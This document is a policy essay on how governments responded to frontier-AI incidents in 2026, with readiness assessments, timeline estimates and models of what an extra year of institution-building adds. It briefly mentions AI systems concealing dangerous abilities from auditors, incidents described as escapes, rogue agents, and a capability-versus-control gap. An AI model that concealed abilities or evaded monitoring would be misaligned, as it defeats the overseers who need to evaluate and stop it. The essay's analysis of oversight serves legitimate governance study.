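CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for a board committee to meet by then to review compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so they need to do little to meet the December deadline. A signatory starting from nothing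 would have four weeks to hire an auditor, with very few to choose from. The dates are still progress, because outsiders can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. But the companies' own boards review compliance, and there is no penalty for failing the review.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and engineering, and the federal personnel office, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's proper role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. It will also examine how companies report breaches and other AI incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump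 Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

Trump had said he would model the group on the Space Force, a military branch that Congress created in 2019. The Super Intelligence Force is much less substantial. It exists by the president's decision alone, and its leaders all have other demanding jobs. Its first purpose is to keep America ahead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

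The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate cases against people and foreign states that misuse AI, and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of the group the department formed in January to challenge state AI laws, so one of its purposes is to remove rules on AI.

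### Counting the responses

The table covers the 136 days before OpenAI's disclosure (from 7 March) and the 136 days that began with it (up to 3 December). It includes the main measures on frontier AI that American, British and EU authorities adopted or began to use. It leaves out bills that haven't passed. It also leaves out American state laws, because governors sign many of them at the same time every year.

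| Date | Measure | New or already under way? | Binding on companies? | Carried out by 3 December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | US testing agreements with three more companies | Extends agreements of 2024 | No | Yes, but the White House had the announcement taken down |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Partly revives Biden-era testing | No | Framework finished on time, but secret |
| By mid-July | Export controls on Anthropic's models | New use of old powers | Yes | Yes, for 19 days |
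| **21 July** | **OpenAI's disclosure** | | | |
| August | EU powers over general-purpose models | Law of 2024 | Yes | Yes, requests for information in August and November |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks under way; channel new | No | Leaders met in November; state of the channel unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord | Resembles pledges of 2023; board committees new | No | First deadlines fall on 31 December |
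| October | Super Intelligence Force | New | No | Set up; report due around February |
| October | British money for the AI Security Institute and a unit on rogue agents | New | No | Announced |
| 5 November | Justice Department task force | Partly absorbs a group from January | No | Set up |
| November | US–China understanding on military AI | Broadens a statement of 2024 | No | Unwritten |

The number of measures rose from three to seven, but only one in each period was binding on companies. The second total would be five if we counted the Justice Department's task force as part of the Super Intelligence Force and the military understanding as part of the dialogue, but there would still be only one binding measure. The only binding measure after July came from a law that the EU had finished two years earlier.

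Britain's October Budget added money for the institute and for investigating incidents like July's. The American centre still has no permanent director and little freedom to publish. ABC News reports that Trump has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. By early December the American government had commissioned two reports on the problem but had not increased the regular budget of the office that tests the models.

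The Mythos shock partly caused the centre's losses. Hindustan Times reported in June that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Bessent had won a larger role for security officials in testing AI. Some colleagues complained that the order assigned a new group work that the centre was already doing. After a shock, politicians want to be seen to act and officials compete to lead the response, so an existing institution can end up weaker even when it has done its job well.

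### Would this have happened anyway?

Sceptics of the burst theory can argue that most of these measures were already in progress before the incidents. The EU's powers took effect on a date legislators set in 2024. California's September laws on AI auditors had been before the legislature since early 2025. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the law firm Pillsbury described New York's and California's laws and a bipartisan draft of federal rules.

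This explains the binding measures very well but the White House's actions less well. In March the administration wanted no new regulators, yet by June it was asking companies for early access to their models. It seems unlikely to have reversed course so quickly without Mythos, and the order's focus on cyber attacks matches what alarmed people about that model. The accord is harder to attribute to any one event, because the incidents, the essays by industry leaders and the approaching midterm elections all encouraged it.

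The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November fit the mixed view of how institutions improve. The AI Office could demand answers because of a law that took years to write, and the escapes gave it something to ask about.

The American case fits less well. Proposals were ready, including audits and incident reporting, and attention was high, but companies got no new legal duties. Political support was missing, as it was after London's smog in 1952. Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA.

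It is also too early to call the American burst a failure, because the December meeting came only four and a half months after OpenAI's July disclosure. Congress took 17 months to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, even with drafts ready, and 17 months from the disclosure would be December 2027.

### Does serious regulation need a Chernobyl?

In a Guardian column in June 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reported that an AI chief executive had predicted that serious regulation would have to wait for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The remark is second-hand, but Russell reported it a month before the Hugging Face attack.

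The American record so far supports it, since neither shock is known to have killed anyone and neither led to a federal law. The EU's record does not, because legislators there gave officials the power to impose large fines before any AI disaster had happened. California and New York also passed binding laws without a disaster, though their maximum fines are so small that the chief executive might not call the laws serious.

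Nuclear history doesn't support the prediction well either. Three Mile Island did far less harm than Chernobyl, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could respond with stricter rules because it already had the power to refuse licences. American officials in 2026 had no such power over AI, so they could ask for promises or stretch an export law. A near miss can be enough when a regulator already has powers, but without such a regulator, supporters of regulation need enough public anger to pass a new law, and that may well take a disaster.

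The notification treaty that followed Chernobyl took about five months. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel about nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, without a catastrophe to prompt them, but their agreement isn't a treaty.

The prediction also overlooks company leaders' influence by implying that only events bring about regulation. Musk and Zuckerberg run two of the companies that Trump's May order would have affected, and their pressure helped delay its signing, though by only 12 days. The order's text was voluntary from the start, and developers would probably resist a binding version harder.

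Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, makes a similar prediction about military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes will keep happening until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". He thinks governments should prepare by working out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or worsen a war, which hardly anyone has done.

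## How many years do frontier-AI institutions need, and what would one more year add?

Few governments had working arrangements for incidents like those of 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries as of 31 August and found that only six had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and near misses. This is a useful starting point for estimating how many more years institutions need.

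### Where 24 countries stand

The World Internet Conference has high-level backing in China. Premier Li Qiang opened its 2026 summit in Wuzhen, according to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the assessment. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution contributed, but the writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself. The assessment gives no country an overall score or rank, which limits how much it can favor any of them.

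Using public documents, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. They then graded each country from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators in six groups. An S or an A counts as a relatively stable arrangement. Some grades require evidence of action. For example, a country can get an A for controlling how AI is released only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024.

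The table gives the share of grades in each group that were S or A. The numbers in brackets are countries out of 24.

| Group | S or A grades | Most common arrangement | Rarest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Money and oversight for the government's own AI governance (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting new risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
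| International cooperation | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and running joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure by companies (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controlling how AI is released (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Responsibility for AI agents (about 8) | Rules on data, supply chains and open models (5) |

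Eight of the 22 indicators fell below 30 percent. Six are in the last column. The other two are rules dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users, and arrangements for recognising foreign certificates and enforcing rules across borders. Most of the eight require regular work, such as filing reports, inspecting systems or running exercises, whereas a government can join an international body or publish a standard once and still be credited for it. On the five-stage scale, many of these countries have founded bodies and given them some legal authority, but few have reached routine use.

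The high mark for standards looks odd, since technical standards for frontier models hardly exist. A country can get an A by adopting an international AI standard word for word, sitting on the international committee and publishing a work plan, even if none of these apply to the most capable models. The low mark for controlling releases may be too harsh, because a country with no frontier developer may never have had a reason to suspend a model.

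The World Internet Conference also counts a missing document as a "no", so secret arrangements, such as the American testing framework, receive little or no credit. France, Germany and Italy share the EU's rules, so their grades are not independent. The 24 countries were chosen partly because public information was available, and the rest of the world is probably less prepared.

Zeng told a Beijing seminar in July that high-income countries were much better prepared, Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI* reported. The finished assessment shows the same gap, but its lowest income group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to say much about poorer countries in general.

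This is the first edition, so it shows where countries stand but not how fast they are moving. It also does not measure harm, so an S on every indicator would not show whether a country's people were safer.

### Adding up the years

The goal assumed here is the fourth stage, routine use, in which developers have binding duties, auditors have standards to test against, there are enough auditors for about eight developers, and an authority routinely checks and penalises companies. Nobody can sensibly estimate when the fifth stage will be reached for rare catastrophes, because their absence proves little.

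The table gives the estimated number of years each step still needs, counted from December 2026 and rounded to the nearest half year. The first row is for the United States because the EU's law is already in force.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law in force | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | Passage in late 2027, late 2028 or late 2029, plus the delay that California, New York or the EU allowed |
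| Standards for frontier models | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | The EU's code of practice, its first harmonised AI standard, and the average European standard |
| Enough auditors | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | The field doubles yearly, or grows by 40 or 20 percent a year |
| Routine enforcement | 1 | 3 | 6 | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's first year, a guess, and GAO's five to seven years for organisational change |
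| All steps in sequence | 5 | 12.5 | 22 | Sum of the four rows |
| First three at once, then enforcement | 2.5 | 6.5 | 12 | Longest of the first three, plus enforcement |

The sequential total is too pessimistic because committees can draft standards and evaluators can hire people before Congress votes. European experts, for example, began drafting while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. If the first three steps overlap completely, the middle estimate is 6.5 years, or mid-2033, with a range of mid-2029 to the end of 2038.

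This estimate depends most on how long the authority takes to learn routine enforcement. If it learned a year faster, the whole process would finish a year earlier. Taking a year off standards would save only six months in the middle case, because the process would then have to wait for the law and the auditors. Taking a year off the law alone, or off the auditors alone, would save nothing. But the enforcement figures are also the weakest, since they come from one unusually quick agency, one guess, and a rule of thumb about reorganisations.

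Europe has started enforcement before its standards exist, using the code of practice in their place. If the AI Office can learn its job while the committees write the standards, the standards become the limiting step, and the middle estimate falls to about 3.5 years, or mid-2030. This assumes that officials will learn most of what they need to enforce a precise standard by enforcing a vague code, which may be too generous.

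The timing of the American law is the hardest to predict, but there are signs of movement. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after incidents. They also expect that states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's failed frontier-AI bill, will reintroduce it in the coming session. If enough large states adopt similar duties, developers may be subject to most of what a national law would require before Congress passes one.

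However, members of Congress are backing incompatible ideas. Crowell & Moring list bills that would make operators of AI agents liable for hacking, have NIST test and verify models, or prohibit models that can improve themselves. Having many bills can help, because sponsors can borrow from rival proposals, but committee leaders still have to choose among them. Some of those leaders are lobbying against a select panel that would take AI away from their committees.

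The range is probably too short, because it is based on laws, standards and agencies that governments and committees eventually finished. In the historical cases with a measured fall in harm, the whole process took a median of about 35 years and never less than 20. Those totals include one stage beyond routine enforcement, but reaching routine enforcement in 2033, ten years after the Bletchley summit, would still be quick. A disaster could bring the federal law forward, but it would speed up the other steps much less because it wouldn't create experienced auditors.

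### What experts expect

Karnofsky warns that mature risk management for AI could take decades, but he means something more demanding than routine enforcement, closer to the numerical risk estimates for nuclear plants.

To rigorously manage the risk that AI helps somebody make a biological weapon, for example, a developer would need to know which steps of the work AI makes easier, for which kinds of people, and by how much. It would also need to know how to recognise a dangerous model and how to stop people from stealing it or retraining it to remove its safeguards. Karnofsky argues that firm answers may be impossible until models that clearly pose the risk exist, and by then the risk may already be large.

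Karnofsky's remedy is to publish rough commitments early and revise them, as software companies do with their products. Google DeepMind did this in early 2024, when it described its first framework as exploratory. Karnofsky also uses the long timescale to argue against both those who want to stop AI development until risk management is mature and those who want to put off regulation until then. If maturity takes decades, both groups would have to wait far longer than they may realise.

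This approach could shorten the standards step, perhaps to the one year in the fast column. It would do little to speed up enforcement, which depends on practice. Karnofsky suggests that critics judge companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions they list. A revision can also weaken a commitment, so critics would have to ask whether new evidence justifies each change.

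European specialists put more weight on enforcement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi run in mid-2024. This is a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree, whereas an ordinary Delphi pushes them towards consensus. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part, with 22 answering the first round and 19 the second. Most came from universities, think tanks and EU institutions.

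In the first round, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Only 28 percent expected robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, although 86 percent wanted it. In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep the EU's law useful as the technology changed. Sufficient enforcement resources ranked first, with 84 percent calling them somewhat or very important. Updating the rules through secondary legislation came next at 78 percent. The shares were lower for writing standards with industry (55 percent) and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision (50 percent). Eighty percent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes.

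The panel was small, so 81 percent means only 18 people. Two respondents in the first round worked in industry, and one in the second. Nobody asked the respondents to estimate a number of years. They answered before the AI Office had any powers, and they disagreed about whether it would become a strong enforcer. Still, people who knew the law well thought its success would depend more on the authorities' resources than on its wording. This is consistent with enforcement being the step that determines the estimate.

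In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) doubts that ordinary regulators or standards bodies can adapt fast enough. He proposes a voluntary version of the licensed verifiers that Fathom promotes. A verifier's certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The verifiers would write their own standards, which could avoid the delays of standards committees.

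But Ball's plan needs a law to create the protection from lawsuits, auditors to do the certifying, and officials who can tell a good certifier from a bad one. The plan would shorten the time in only one of the table's four rows. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper.

### Three models of an extra year

Suppose effectiveness runs from 0, where institutions prevent none of the harm they could prevent, to 1, where they prevent all of it. Nobody can measure this for frontier AI, so the numbers here only illustrate how the models differ.

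In a steady model, each year adds the same amount, say 0.1. An extra year is then worth 0.1 whenever it comes.

In a model with a ceiling, current knowledge limits how effective institutions can become, and each year they close a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the ceiling is 0.8 and they close a fifth of the gap each year, an extra year adds 0.1 when effectiveness is 0.3, but only 0.04 when it is 0.6. Research that raised the ceiling to 0.9 would add 0.02 in the first year and 0.1 in the long run.

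In a jump model, reforms arrive at random at a rate of λ per year, and each adds J. The average gain per year is λ × J. With λ = 0.5 (one reform every two years on average) and J = 0.2, it is 0.1, the same as in the steady model. But the chance of no reform in a given year is e^−λ, or about 61 percent. The chance of exactly one is about 30 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 9 percent. The chance of no reform in five years is about 8 percent.

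Institutions also lose capacity. Staff leave, budgets shrink, and presidents remove directors, as happened at the American centre in 2026. If institutions lose a fraction δ of their effectiveness E each year, the average net gain is λ × J − δ × E. The table shows what an extra year adds in each case. The last two rows assume a yearly loss of 10 percent.

| Model | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.6 |
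|---|---|---|
| Steady | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Ceiling of 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Jumps, on average | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Jumps, in 61 percent of years | 0 | 0 |
| Jumps with loss, on average | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Jumps with loss, in 61 percent of years | −0.03 | −0.06 |

With losses of 20 percent a year, institutions would on average stop improving at 0.5. After that, an extra year would add nothing unless it came with more reforms or smaller losses. Giving the American centre a permanent director and stable funding might help as much as giving it a new power, because it would reduce the loss rate, δ.

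Ignoring losses, an extra year adds the same amount on average under the steady and jump models. But people who want an extra year often want institutions to reach a particular level before transformative AI arrives. Suppose institutions are at 0.5 and need to reach 0.6. They are certain to get there in one year under the steady model, but have only a 39 percent chance under the jump model. If they need 0.7, one year is certain to be too short under the steady model, but they still have a 39 percent chance under the jump model. So an extra year is less likely to be enough under the jump model if institutions are nearly ready, but more likely if they are far behind.

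A year without reforms adds more if officials use it to prepare. Suppose they spend such a year drafting rules and training staff, and this raises J from 0.2 to 0.25. The average gain in each later year then rises from 0.1 to 0.125, so after four years the preparation has added 0.1 in total, as much as a year in the steady model. There is some historical support for this, since governments with a proposal ready passed rules within 17 months of a disaster, while those without one took about six years. However, the drafts have to stay relevant for those four years.

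Slowing AI down could also change λ. If developers released fewer new models, there might be fewer incidents to provoke reform. Halving λ to 0.25 would halve the average gain and leave 78 percent of years with no reform. That is a weak reason to want more incidents, because they also harm people. A slowdown would probably come with intense political attention, which could raise λ.

### What a year would buy in practice

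Each step in the estimate seems to follow a different model. The supply of auditors has grown fairly steadily. Another year of growth at 40 percent would add roughly 15 auditor-years to the present supply of just under 40, but about 100 are needed. Enforcement improves with practice. In another year the AI Office could complete one full round of questions, answers and follow-up with the main developers, and perhaps open its first formal investigation.

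Standards can advance only so far, because committees can't standardise tests that nobody has invented. Federal law changes in occasional large steps. An extra year gives Congress another chance to act, but in any single year it will most likely pass no law.

An extra year therefore fairly reliably adds some auditors and some experience, along with a chance of a law. These are worth more together than separately. In the United States, 15 more auditor-years would achieve little if developers could still decide what the auditors see. The same auditors would be more useful in Europe, where developers must already answer the regulator. If each part is useless without the others, an extra year helps only when it improves the weakest one, which is the law in the United States and standards in Europe.

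The value of an extra year also depends on when transformative AI arrives. The middle estimate is that institutions need 6.5 years to reach routine enforcement. If transformative AI came in two years, they would be about 31 percent of the way there, and a third year would take them to 46 percent. If it came in ten years, routine enforcement would have been in place for more than three years, and one more year would matter much less. These percentages assume steady progress, and institutions that are 46 percent finished may not provide 46 percent of the protection.

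### Could AI speed up the regulators?

All these estimates might be too long, because AI tools could speed up the work. An AI system can already read logs that no human team would have time to read, and it could compare a company's safety plan with the company's records. Ball argues that nobody can predict what kinds of governance will be possible later, because AI will transform governments as well.

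If AI halved the time for standards, auditors and enforcement but didn't speed up the law, the total in the middle case with overlap would fall from 6.5 years to 4.5, with three years for the law and another year and a half for enforcement. The law would then be the last of the first three steps to finish. Even if AI reduced the time for the other steps to zero, the law would still take three years. Legislative negotiations take time mostly because people disagree, and better drafting won't change legislators' votes.

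The time it takes to develop standards might not halve either, because committees spend much of it settling disagreements. AI can describe the options for a pass mark, but it can't make the choice legitimate. Companies could also use AI to send committees more and longer comments, which people would then have to resolve.

Auditors have the most to gain, but METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations was discouraging. Auditors would also often be using a model from one of the companies they are examining. If a model might conceal a dangerous ability, they can't simply trust a similar model to find it. They could reduce this problem by using several developers' models and checking a sample of the results by hand, though this would use up some of the time saved.

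Developers will have the same tools, usually earlier and with far more computing power. If AI doubled the speed of both regulators and developers, regulators would be no better able to keep up, and steps that only people can take, such as hearings and court cases, would lag further behind.

### Can institutions gain on AI at all?

Even steady gains might not be enough if AI improves faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the gap as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters for safety, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. At recent doubling times, the length of task that AI can complete grows three- to eightfold a year, much faster than any safety institute is growing.

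The two quantities have no common unit, however, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this and add that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Safeguards may have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be dangerous. A model that completes tasks eight times as long doesn't necessarily need eight times as many inspectors.

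The objection is also weaker against an extra year than it first appears. If transformative AI arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, it will be about as capable on arrival, because that level of capability is what makes it transformative. Institutions will have had one more year, so the gap on arrival will be smaller by whatever they gained. Fast progress before then can still do harm, but it doesn't cancel that gain.

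AI progress reduces the gain by making institutions' knowledge obsolete. If a third of what they know goes out of date each year, a steady gain of 0.1 a year can sustain effectiveness of at most about 0.3. An extra year would therefore be worth more if companies released fewer new models during it.

Rules that age slowly, such as duties to report incidents or admit inspectors, would help too. Ball recommends regulating the companies that build frontier models rather than the models themselves, because developers update models almost weekly. Legislators could still cause problems by freezing the rules. According to Keith, Fiefia argued to the panel against a federal law that would override state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

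The timing of the extra year also matters. Karnofsky argues that testers learn most once the models that pose a risk exist, which would make a late year worth more for standards. Auditing and enforcement need years of lead time, and a late year can't make up for hiring that should have started in 2027. Governments that expect to slow AI down later would therefore still need to build auditing and enforcement capacity now.
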